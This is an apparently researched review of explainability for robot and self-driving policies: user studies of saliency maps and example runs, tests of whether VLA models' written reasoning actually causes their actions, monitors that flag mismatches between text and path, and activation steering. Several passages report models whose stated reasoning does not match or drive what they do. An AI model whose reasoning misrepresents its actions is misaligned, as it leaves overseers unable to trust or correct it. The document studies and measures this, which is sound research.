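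Even a driver who understands the car correctly may not act in time. MIT News suggests that a driver who knew about the cyclist problem could slow down or take over sooner. On the track, the driver became more careful from one run to the next, but had time to think between runs. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the project's website describes CW-Net as a proof of concept and says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a commercial display must not distract them.

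Kenny and colleagues expect the method to work for drones, surgical robots and vision-language-action models (VLAs) too. Motional's planner suited the method because it already scored a list of complete paths, and traffic scenes have familiar labels. A VLA that folds laundry produces joint movements directly, and someone would first have to decide which concepts distinguish a good fold from a bad one, then label a very large number of examples. Kenny and colleagues suggest that future systems might discover concepts without labels, which would save that work, but people would then have to work out what each concept means.

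## Can people predict a robot from explanations and example runs?

People can often predict a robot's next action after watching well-chosen example runs or reading a good description of its goal. Most of the evidence comes from small, simple tasks, and predictions get worse when the situation differs from the examples. Showing people which inputs a network is sensitive to has helped much less. With most methods, people also misjudge how well they understand the robot.

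These are post-hoc methods, so they leave the trained policy unchanged, and someone has to check separately whether their explanations are faithful.

### Four kinds of explanation

A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most affect the policy's output. The score behind each mark is called an attribution. De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, compute it for a wheeled robot by taking a derivative:

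gᵢ = ∂v / ∂sᵢ

Here v is the forward speed the policy commands, and sᵢ is one distance reading from the robot's laser scanner. Suppose the delivery robot would go 0.3 metres per second faster for each extra metre of free space ahead, but only 0.02 faster for each extra metre on its right. The scores are 0.3 and 0.02, so the map highlights whatever is ahead. An engineer can use the map to see which readings would change the speed if they changed slightly. The map can't show why the robot turns left, because steering is a separate output and needs its own map.

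A reward forecast shows how much reward a network predicts the robot will earn at each coming step. If the delivery robot earns 10 points for reaching the lift, a forecast of 0 points for 30 steps and then 9 points suggests it will probably get there after about 30 steps, but doesn't show the route. A predicted success rate is easier to read, but it can conflict with experience. In the instructions for *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), a robot arm is predicted to pour corn into a pan successfully 8 times in 10, although it has managed only 3 of 5 attempts at a similar task.

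A language description gives the robot's action, aim or reason in a sentence. It can address almost any question, but a separate program has to generate it, and that program may have little information about how the policy works.

A policy summary is a small set of example runs, chosen to teach people how the robot behaves. Suppose a new porter thinks it equally likely that the delivery robot always passes people on the left or that it takes whichever side has more room. A run in which it passes on the left, where there is more room, fits both rules and teaches him nothing. A run in which it squeezes past on the left despite plenty of room on the right fits only one. Bayes' rule gives the effect of an example on his beliefs:

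P(rule | example) ∝ P(example | rule) × P(rule)

The second run raises the probability of "always left" from 0.5 to 1. Summary software can use this calculation to choose the examples that should teach a person most.

The nurse might ask about a habit, such as why the robot keeps swinging left. According to *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), existing methods can explain one action, one run or a whole policy, but researchers had no formal definition of a behaviour that recurs across many runs. *BXRL* defines such a behaviour with a measure m(π), a number for how strongly a policy shows the pattern, such as the share of people the robot passes on the left. The paper proposes ways to adapt three existing methods to explain that number, but does not implement any of them.

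### Can people tell what a robot is trying to do?

An explanation of one action may reveal little about a robot's long-term goal. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) notes that feature attribution can identify what influenced an action without showing how the action serves the objective, or how the robot expects to deal with the consequences. For example, one delivery robot might be trained to reach the lift quickly and another only to keep away from people. Both might swerve left around a nurse, and their networks might be most sensitive to her position. Their saliency maps would look alike, but once past her, one robot would drive to the lift and the other might park in an empty corner.

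Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could tell such goals apart. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts, but can briefly eat the ghosts after eating an energy pill. One agent earned rewards for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it survived, so it learned to lose a life quickly.

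The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each person saw game positions with an explanation, chose the agent's goal from the four options and rated their confidence. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Correct when confident or very confident | Felt understanding, out of 5 |
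|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting in a similar position | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the video clearly beat guessing for every goal, though accuracy still ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. The reward forecast beat guessing mostly because people recognised the agent that was trying to die 50.5% of the time. Only that agent had negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, people using the forecast scored close to chance.

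With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People most often thought the agent whose goal was to die was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map works only if the features people consider important for a goal match those the network uses. A person who sees a highlighted ghost may assume the agent is avoiding it when the agent is heading straight for it.

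People were confident or very confident in 47% of their answers about saliency maps, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. They felt they understood the sentences about the next action almost as well as the videos, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. Across the study, accuracy was only weakly related to confidence and was not correlated with ratings of understanding or ease. More confident answers were generally more accurate only for the videos, where 31.2% of "unconfident" answers and 60.3% of "very confident" ones were correct.

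The video probably helped because people saw more of the agent's behaviour. It came from the agent's training, so it is a good guide only if the finished agent still behaves that way. Towers had helped to develop both of the highest-scoring methods, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The study had no group that saw the game positions without any explanation. Towers and colleagues add that some participants found the survey confusing and that four questions per method is few.

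Researchers can easily train agents with known goals in games, but the screen in Ms. Pacman shows the whole maze, and the agent chooses from a few moves. A delivery robot detects only part of the corridor, moves continuously and can misread its sensors. Its supervisor also usually knows its assigned goal and needs to know where it will go next or why it failed. The results therefore don't rule out that saliency maps could help answer those narrower questions. The overconfidence is more likely to apply to robots too, because it doesn't seem specific to games.

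### Saliency maps on a moving robot

De Heuvel and colleagues studied a narrower question with a simulated robot that had learned to navigate by reinforcement learning. In virtual reality, 24 people watched it drive among five objects for three seconds, then ranked the objects by their importance to the robot's decisions. In half the trials, white outlines marked the objects, with thicker lines for higher attribution scores.

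The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how well people's rankings of the five objects agreed with the correct ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. People averaged 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without, a significant difference. Ignoring ties, this means they put about 76% of pairs in the right order with the outlines and 71% without.

This is a small gain, given that the correct ranking came from the same scores that set the thickness of the outlines. The task tested whether people could read the display, not whether the scores captured everything that influenced the robot or whether people could predict its path. The software also rescaled the scores so that the highest was always 1, so an object could get the thickest outline even if it barely affected the robot's speed. And because the software ignored the sign of each score, people couldn't tell whether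 moving an object away would make the robot speed up or slow down.

People felt better able to perceive, understand and predict the robot when they saw the outlines, with an average rating of 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.6 with no display. Their ratings rose just as much when they saw only the robot's laser beams, even though the beams did not significantly improve their rankings. Neither display had a significant effect on ratings of trust.

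Saliency maps may be more useful to engineers looking for a fault. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) applies them to robots that follow written directions, including a Unitree G1 humanoid. In one failure, the model was told to pass by a stove but turned towards it. The map showed that the model had located the stove correctly, but the word scores were higher for "stove" than for "passing by". An engineer could then reword the instruction and run the model again.

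### What happens when a description is wrong

A description in words can include the robot's goal, which people would have to guess from a saliency map. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) produce such descriptions in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They fit a decision tree to the robot's behaviour, take the path of tests that leads to the current action, and have a language model turn that path into an explanation.

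The main test used a simulated rescue in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer robot clears rubble and a medic robot treats victims. Under one strategy, the robots explore every room first. Under another, they clear rubble and treat victims as soon as they find them. A robot heading east might be following either strategy. When the robots were exploring first, the language model GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 such ambiguous cases if it had the tree's path. It identified the strategy in none of them if it had only samples of the robot's past behaviour, because it assumed that a rescue robot would go straight to the rescue.

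In a study with 29 university students, participants watched a robot move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. They were significantly more accurate with the tree-based explanations than with no explanation or with explanations based on past behaviour. The tree-based explanations also led to better predictions than a plain list of the same tests, so the wording helped too. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the tree-based explanations and ones written by a human expert.

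Participants predicted the robot's behaviour better with the tree-based explanations than with the ones based on past behaviour, but they did not significantly prefer them. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the robot's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of a different robot.

They were also unable to spot false statements. When asked to mark anything incorrect or illogical, they made marks that had no significant relationship to the actual errors. Their predictions were not significantly worse when the explanations contained errors. The errors may have concerned details that didn't affect the next move, or the study may have been too small to detect the harm. A false detail might still badly mislead an operator looking for the cause of a failure. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent such errors because they cannot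 rely on users to catch them.

The tree's path also covers only the robot's current aim. When a robot following the rescue strategy was about to complete that aim, GPT-4, given the explanation, predicted the next action correctly in only 8 of 20 cases. Explanations may need to include what the robot will do afterwards. Because the method relies on a tree, it can't yet explain a policy that works directly from camera images.

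### Learning from example runs

Example runs show what the robot does, so they avoid false statements. In *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans*, Qian and Unhelkar (2024) used example runs to teach 24 people about a physical robot that sorts blocks into two bins. Participants could watch examples chosen by software or set up their own. Half used only an animated version of the robot, and the other half could also use the real one.

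Afterwards, participants predicted what the robot would do with new arrangements of blocks. The group that used only the animation was right 97% of the time, and the group that also used the real robot was right every time. They had seen fewer than 0.1% of the possible arrangements. But the robot followed a simple rule of taking tall blocks before small ones and red before green. The researchers had computed this policy from a written reward instead of training a neural network. Every participant received examples, so the study did not measure how well people would have predicted without them.

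Predictions were worse for situations the robot wasn't designed for, such as unexpected objects on the table or changed lighting. People who had used only the animation scored 75%, and those who had also used the real robot scored 81%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.20). Participants nevertheless rated the real robot as very important to their learning. One participant tested the robot by putting a shoe on the table. Such tests can reveal failures that an animation leaves out, but few people will think of every object a robot might encounter.

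Telling people a robot's rule doesn't always enable them to predict what it will do. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, described a simulated robot's goal to 33 people online, for instance that it would go to the closest door but avoid door 4. The participants then averaged only 6.0 correct answers out of 12 in one task and 9.1 out of 12 in another, though some may not have been paying attention.

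### Testing people while teaching them

Qian and colleagues' software uses short quizzes to identify what a person has misunderstood about the robot, then chooses examples to correct those beliefs. It also allows for the fact that the person may misunderstand an example. If the porter has answered half of his quiz questions correctly, the software counts the next example at half its full effect. Its estimate of his belief in "always left" then rises from 0.5 to 0.75 instead of 1.

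Thirty students used the system to learn how a simulated robot behaved after a software update. All of them took quizzes, but only half received examples tailored to their answers. The rest received standard examples. The students then ranked the robot's objectives by priority. Those with tailored examples scored 86% in a navigation task and 88% in a rescue task, against 71% and 77% for the others. Practice at answering questions is unlikely to explain the difference, since both groups had it.

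In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) also chose demonstrations based on people's test answers. This reduced the regret in those answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is the reward a robot would lose by taking the route a person predicted instead of the best one. If the best route earns 10 points and the predicted route earns 7, the regret is 3. Unlike a count of correct answers, regret gives partial credit for predicting a route that is almost as good as the best one.

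There is less support for making people work harder during the lesson. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people how two simulated robots choose their routes. One group predicted routes in practice tests, a second also explained its predictions in writing, and a third saw a wrong route and had to explain the error and correct it. The wrong routes were common mistakes from an earlier study. Anyone who answered wrongly then saw the correct route. Thirty people returned for another test a day or so later.

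The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups that wrote explanations or corrected errors improved slightly between the two tests, while the group that only made predictions got slightly worse. These differences were not significant (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for regret), yet Narayan writes in the thesis's abstract that the findings suggest better retention. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40. Some participants wrote brief or nonsensical explanations, so they may not have done the extra thinking the method depends on.

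Judging by their written answers, people who tried to work out what the robot gained or lost from each feature of the map tended to predict better than those who copied earlier demonstrations. This may be because a copied route is little help on a new map, but people who are good at the task may also be more likely to reason about gains and losses.

Accurate examples can also mislead people. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns that each robot's most likely sequence of tasks, shown separately, may not reflect what the robots most likely do together. For example, the pharmacy might be the most common first stop for each of two delivery robots, even though they never both start there in the same run.

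These studies suggest that people predict best when they have seen where the robot's behaviour leads, when the teaching responds to their mistakes, and when the test resembles the lesson. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, and naming a game-playing agent's goal from a single position is harder than predicting which block a robot will pick up. The reverse world model described earlier also helped people by showing a concrete scene, although its images showed what should have been there rather than what would happen next.

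### Does working with a robot every day help?

Most people will start working with a robot without taking a course on it first. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants for five weeks while a robot patrolled their rehabilitation unit. The robot warned them by phone if it found a patient on the floor, a patient standing alone or a door that should have been open. In a questionnaire, the staff answered factual questions about the robot, such as what it does after a closed-door alarm, and said how well they felt they understood each topic.

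Nineteen people answered the same questions just before and just after a hands-on tutorial. On topics the tutorial covered, such as how to silence an alarm, correct answers rose from 13% to 42%. On topics it didn't cover, such as how the robot detects a closed door, they rose only from 24% to 30%, which was not significant. People's feeling that they understood these uncovered topics still rose from 0.16 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently because they had learned about other topics.

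Staff who had spent more hours logged in to the robot's app felt that they understood the robot better, but they did not score significantly higher on topics they had been able to learn about. On topics they had no way to learn about, they scored lower the more they had used it (r = −0.40). Gebellí and colleagues think that people made plausible guesses about what they didn't know and were never corrected. The exact correlations are uncertain because the same people answered several questionnaires and the group changed with shifts and holidays. The robot used standard navigation software, not a learned driving policy.

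Asking the nurse in the corridor a few questions about unfamiliar situations, then giving her the right answers, could show her what she doesn't know about the robot.

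## Does a robot's written reasoning show why it acts?

Some robots write a sentence or a short plan before they move. In a few of them, changing the text changes the movement as a reader would expect, so the text helps cause the movement. Others would move in much the same way whatever they had written. A reader can't tell from the text alone which kind of robot wrote it, because text that plays no part in a decision can still be sensible and match the action.

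These robots run reasoning VLAs, which first generate text about the scene and the robot's next step, then use that text as another input when they generate the action. The text can therefore influence the action, unlike an explanation that a separate language model writes afterwards. This is why developers present the text as something people can inspect and correct.

### How the text reaches the action

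DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms, goes through the same cycle for every chunk of movement, as Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, describe:

1. The network receives a camera image and a written instruction, such as "turn on the stove".
2. It generates text that names the objects it needs and the next motion.
3. It takes the image, the instruction and the text together and outputs ten small movements.
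4. The arm carries them out, and the cycle starts again with a new image and new text.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models generate a sentence about what the car should do and why, then plan a path for the next few seconds. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the developers used reinforcement learning to make the text match the driving.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the process as

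π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

where o is the observation, z the text and a the action. The observation appears in both factors on the right. The network can therefore work out the action from the image and ignore the text.

Suppose the delivery robot writes "A nurse is ahead, so I will pass on the left" and swings left. Suppose its steering follows the formula s = 0.9r + 0.1w, where a positive s means left and a negative s means right. Here r is 1 if there is a reflection on the floor and 0 if there isn't, while w is 1 if the text contains "left" and −1 if it contains "right". If there is a reflection and an engineer changes "left" to "right", s falls only from 1.0 to 0.8 and the robot still swings left. If she instead covers the lamp that causes the reflection, r becomes 0 and the text alone determines the direction. The text therefore affects which way the robot turns only when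 there is no reflection.

Three properties of such text are easy to confuse. It can improve the robot's performance, in which case Foutter and colleagues call it functional. It can agree with the action. It can also have caused the action, which faithfulness requires. In the corridor with the reflection, the robot's text agrees with the turn but hardly contributed to it. The text might still be functional, for instance if learning to write about people taught the network to notice them.

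### Checking the text for consistency

Foutter and colleagues divide a driving model's text into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision. They then check five things:

- The description matches the camera image.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The decision follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the decision.
- The path also fits the justification.

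The last check catches a robot that writes "the nurse is close, so I should slow down and keep left" but then decides only to keep left, and does so at full speed.

Text that is faithful in this strict sense, where each step determines the next and the action depends on nothing else, must pass all five checks. But passing them doesn't prove that the robot worked this way. The corridor robot could write a consistent account even if the reflection determined where it steered. The argument also assumes that the network uses words as people do. If a robot always turned right because it had written "left", its text would fail a check even though that text caused the turn.

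Better driving does not reliably come with better written reasoning. Foutter and colleagues used 200 driving samples to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. The researchers also recorded which version's path was closer to an expert driver's. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the later version also had the better text, but it also improved in cases where neither text matched the scene or the annotator preferred the earlier text. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which seems right for one annotator and 200 samples split into several groups.

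They then trained a different driving model to be consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, labelled pairs such as a justification and a path as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 texts, its labels matched the majority view of four human annotators 87 to 95% of the time. A smaller network, Pinocchio, learned to reproduce these labels, and the driving model earned rewards for accurate paths and for text that Pinocchio judged consistent. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States.

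| Training | Average path error | Passed all five checks | Description matched image | Path fitted justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio raised overall consistency by 4 percentage points over the best alternative and by 18 over training for accuracy alone, but its path error was about 4% higher than with accuracy-only training. Gemini both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the model may partly have learned to match Gemini's judgments. The scores measure agreement between the text and the path, so they can't show that the text caused the path.

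For a harder test, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards, including fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately in both its text and its path in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They report this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three. The gap was larger for paths alone, with appropriate responses in 31.8% of scenes compared with 15.4%.

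### What happens when someone changes the text?

Researchers can test whether text causes an action by replacing the text, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the action changes. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to three models in a driving simulator.

The written reasoning of a driving model called ORION evidently affects how the car drives, but the meaning of that reasoning does not. ORION seemed the most trustworthy model at first. At speeds of 2 to 4 metres per second, its action matched its text 96.5% of the time when the text called for acceleration and 85.7% when it called for slowing down. The researchers then took one text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. The car's planned distance over the next three seconds fell by an average of 0.44 metres. When they shuffled the words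 into random order, it fell by 0.43 metres. ORION's text and actions agree because both depend on the same images.

Alpamayo 1.5 showed almost the opposite pattern. When it was 10 to 20 metres from a car blocking its lane, its actions matched its text only 13% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues explain that Alpamayo models tend to brake early, so they are already crawling while the text still calls for braking. But changing the text changed the driving in the expected direction. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a stopped car shortened the distance the model planned to travel in two seconds by 0.35 or 0.39 metres, and text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. On another route, the car got stuck in all four trials while its text described obstacles that weren't there, such as speed bumps and animals. When given text calling for acceleration, it finished the route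 every time.

The simulator looks different from the real footage that Alpamayo learned from, which probably weakens the influence of the images, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used real footage and found that the text had much less influence than the images (*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*). They measured how far an edit to the text moved the planned path, subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept its meaning, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text moved the path 14 to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text hardly moved the path, presumably because the images usually lead to the same path anyway.

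Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction given in each model's text with the side on which its planned path ended. AutoVLA, another driving model, ended on the side given in its text in 187 of 202 scenes, while Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155. But changing the meaning of AutoVLA's text affected its path less than deleting the text did. A passenger could use AutoVLA's text to predict a turn, but could not reliably change the turn by editing the direction in the text.

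The result for Alpamayo may look worse than it is. If a car nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend, its path still ends on the right, and this test would count that as a contradiction.

### When a car does not do what it wrote

A mismatch between text and path can be a useful warning even if nobody knows whether the text influences the car. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 texts from Alpamayo 1.5 and the paths it planned. They judged 50 of the texts unreliable, mostly for misdescribing the scene. In 26 of the other 100 cases, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

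Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety, so these figures are not error rates for everyday driving, but they still allow a comparison between manoeuvres. The text was reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping but only 16 of 42 lane changes, where a passenger would probably most want an explanation. They also built an automatic monitor that compares the path with the lane, so that ordinary bends don't count as turns. It caught most of the unsafe mismatches but often raised false alarms.

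In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to rare situations such as roadworks and accidents. Every steering and acceleration action in a model's written reasoning had to match its planned path. Depending on the model, at least one action failed to match in 50 to 97% of scenarios. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of the models tested, but its reasoning and path matched fully in only 14% of scenarios.

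When the text and path disagreed, the text was a poor explanation of what the car did, but it usually contained the better plan. Wagner and colleagues extracted the stated actions, carried them out with a simple model of the car's motion, and typically got better paths than the models' own.

A model that reasons well about causes does not necessarily drive well, either. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether a car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Across the models, accuracy on these questions did not correlate with the accuracy of their planned paths, though a modest correlation could easily go undetected with so few models.

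### Can people repair a robot's behaviour by correcting its text?

Embodied Chain-of-Thought, introduced in 2024, trained a robot policy to reason step by step in text before acting, partly so that people could correct it. Trinh and colleagues recount that its developers used human feedback to rewrite the text once per attempt. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. The robot had the right instruction from the start, and the new text corrected the robot's own mistakes.

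Trinh and colleagues tested whether correct text could also make up for a wrong instruction. They ran DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks that share one scene, so the robot can't tell from the image which task to do. With the right instruction, it succeeded in 97.3% of 600 attempts. When the researchers changed the object named in the instruction, the robot wrote text that matched the wrong instruction, and its success rate fell to 11.5%. They then kept the wrong instruction but replaced the text with what the robot would have written for the same image if given the right instruction. Success rose to 59.3%.

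Restoring the text recovered 47.8 percentage points, and success improved on all ten tasks, by between 10 and 87 points. This is strong evidence that the text influences what the robot does, because nothing else in its input named the right goal. But success was still 38.0 points below normal, and Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15. Apparently, either the wrong instruction kept some of its influence or the conflict between the two texts itself lowered success. Wrong text can also mislead the robot, so developers need to control who can edit it.

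Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, corrected text automatically in DeepThinkVLA and Alpamayo 1.5. Their method, TRUST, uses a second network to estimate, from the image and the words so far, how likely the finished text is to be correct. When the estimate is low, TRUST changes the odds of the possible next words. Suppose Alpamayo gives "accelerate" a probability of 0.6 and "slow" 0.4, and the second network's log-odds of a correct text are 0.2 higher after "slow". TRUST multiplies the odds of "slow" by exp(15 × 0.2), or about 20, which raises its probability to 0.93.

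With TRUST, the share of Alpamayo's texts that another AI model judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 simulated clips where the uncorrected car had strayed far from the human driver's path, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Because these clips were chosen for having gone badly, any second attempt had an advantage. But a simpler method, which picked the best of four texts and took about as long, did not reduce collisions on the same clips. Over all 888 clips, TRUST reduced collisions only slightly, and the reduction was not significant.

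TRUST improved DeepThinkVLA's text too. Statements about whether the robot was holding something were correct 90.2% of the time, up from 69.3%. Yet DeepThinkVLA completed 78.3% of its tasks with the corrections and 78.9% without them. In a separate test of 100 attempts, removing the text entirely did no measurable harm. When uncorrected text called for gripping or releasing, the gripper made the stated movement 9% of the time and the opposite movement 15% of the time. Otherwise it barely moved. Some of the text may have referred to a later moment, but that would not explain the opposite movements.

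This seems to contradict the repair test on the same model, but the text played a different role in each experiment. Trinh and colleagues made the text the only input that named the right object. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, and the cameras could often show whether the gripper was holding anything, so the corrected text probably gave the network little new information.

Timing also limits how much control a person gets from editable text. DeepThinkVLA writes new text after every ten movements, and Trinh and colleagues replaced that text every time. Nobody could do that by hand while the robot works, so a correction would have to stay in force until the operator withdrew it. Automatic correction can also be slow. With TRUST, Alpamayo took about 2.3 seconds per planning step on a powerful processor, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers more than 30 metres in that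 time.

### Testing actions against the plan before moving

Developers can also make a robot follow its text by rejecting actions that don't fit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, call their version of this SEAL. It needs no extra training of the robot's policy and works as follows:

1. The robot writes the next step of its plan, such as "pick up the soup".
2. The policy generates ten candidate sequences of movements for that step.
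3. A simulator predicts where each sequence will lead.
4. A vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the written step.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

Generating several candidates helps because the policy's movements vary. If each candidate independently has a 30% chance of carrying out the step, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the policy can't perform the step at all, extra candidates don't help.

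In simulated tasks like those in its training data, SEAL succeeded 94 to 97% of the time. On new combinations of familiar skills, it beat earlier methods by up to 15%. With a different camera viewpoint and background, it succeeded only 45% of the time, more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method. The written plans for familiar tasks were largely reliable, and most failures came from movements that didn't follow them.

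In SEAL, the written step determines which of the ten candidate sequences the robot carries out, regardless of how the policy uses the text, if the vision-language model judges correctly. An engineer who wants to know why the robot chose one sequence can look at the step and the predicted images.

Wu and colleagues predicted outcomes with copies of the test simulator, so the results depend on unusually good predictions. A real robot would need a digital twin or a learned world model, and the world models described earlier often showed success where the robot would have failed. SEAL also checks only whether the movements match the plan, so if the robot plans to fetch the wrong tin, SEAL makes it more likely to do so.

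### Reasoning that nobody can read

Some developers are giving up on text because it is too coarse for controlling movement. A sentence such as "Put the cup on the shelf" covers many short movements and contains almost none of the geometry needed for the next one. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) describes a model that reasons in lists of numbers and never turns them into words, so a person can't read its reasoning. Another network can still build on that reasoning, because during training a second copy of the network has to use the same numbers to predict the right actions.

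On two real robots, this model raised average success on parts of tasks by 40.4% and 26.3% over π0.5, a strong VLA baseline. If such gains hold up elsewhere, developers will have a good reason to drop readable reasoning, and engineers will have to look for the causes of a robot's actions in the network's internal activations.

### Which robots' text can people use?

People can use DeepThinkVLA's written reasoning to control which object it goes for when the image and the instruction leave the choice unclear. Its statements about gripping poorly predict what the gripper will do, and correcting them has not made the robot more successful.

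Alpamayo 1.5's text gives people some insight into the car's decision to slow down or drive on, and some control over it. Text about braking makes the car brake, so the stated reason may be part of the real one, but the text often misdescribes the scene. Its descriptions of left and right are currently unreliable. People can usually tell from AutoVLA's text which way the car will turn, and from ORION's whether it will speed up or slow down, but they can't rely on either text to explain the action or to change it.

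These are judgements about the text itself. The experiments did not measure whether reading it helps people predict what the robot will do, so whether it gives them insight is still untested.

A written plan could help people catch mistakes that safety filters miss. If the hospital robot writes "taking this medicine to Ward 3", a nurse who knows the medicine belongs in Ward 5 can catch the mistake before the robot arrives. She can rely on the plan only if the robot goes to the ward it names, and changing "3" to "5" will help only if the robot then changes course. Engineers can test both conditions before the robot carries any medicine.

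## Can engineers read and steer a robot through its internal activations?

Engineers can read a lot from a robot's internal activations, even if the robot never puts its reasoning into words. They can also make an arm move lower or reach for a different object by overwriting some of those activations. But a network can contain information that has no effect on what the robot does, so engineers have to test for an effect separately. Steering also requires access to the network, which operators don't normally have.

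### From recording activations to changing them

An activation is a number that a network computes on the way from its input to its output. A VLA works in layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations for every patch of the camera image, every word of the instruction and every part of the coming action. The network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change with every new image. Engineers use four main tools to study them:

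- A probe is a simple formula, usually linear, that engineers train to estimate something from the activations. For the delivery robot, it might estimate the distance to the nurse.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few patterns, or features, from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary without labels, and an engineer might then notice that one feature is active whenever a trolley is in view.
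- Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. An engineer could copy one layer's activations from a corridor without a reflection into a run with one, and see whether the robot still swings left.
- Steering sets chosen activations to new values while the robot runs. An engineer could strengthen a feature that seems to mean "slow" and check whether the robot slows down.

Probes and autoencoders show what information the network contains, while patching and activation steering test whether that information affects the robot's actions. Suppose one layer of the delivery robot's network has an activation r for the brightness of the reflection and another, n, for the distance to the nurse, and the robot sets its steering to s = 0.9r + 0n. A probe can estimate the nurse's distance perfectly from n, but changing n does not change the steering. An engineer who relied on the probe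 would wrongly conclude that the nurse's distance affects how the robot steers.

The same caution applies to features that merely accompany a failure. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds features that are more active in one type of failure than in successful runs. Engineers might use such a feature as an alarm, but they would have to change it during a run to learn whether it contributes to the failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses steering to test this.

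### Turning up "slow"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a way to steer VLAs without training an autoencoder. They worked with the feed-forward block, a part of each layer whose output is a weighted sum:

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, which depends on the input, and wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the output in proportion to its activation. VLAs are built from networks that write text, so engineers can convert each wᵢ into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The top-scoring words suggest what the neuron represents. For one neuron in the network π0 was built from, they included "mouse", "keyboard" and "clavier", the French word for keyboard.

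Häon and colleagues examined ten random neurons per layer and found recognisable patterns about as often after robot training as before. They then selected groups of neurons whose top words suggested concepts such as "fast", "slow" and "up", and fixed their activations at α while the robot ran. If a neuron's activation would have been 0.5 and α is 10, its contribution to the output becomes 20 times as large.

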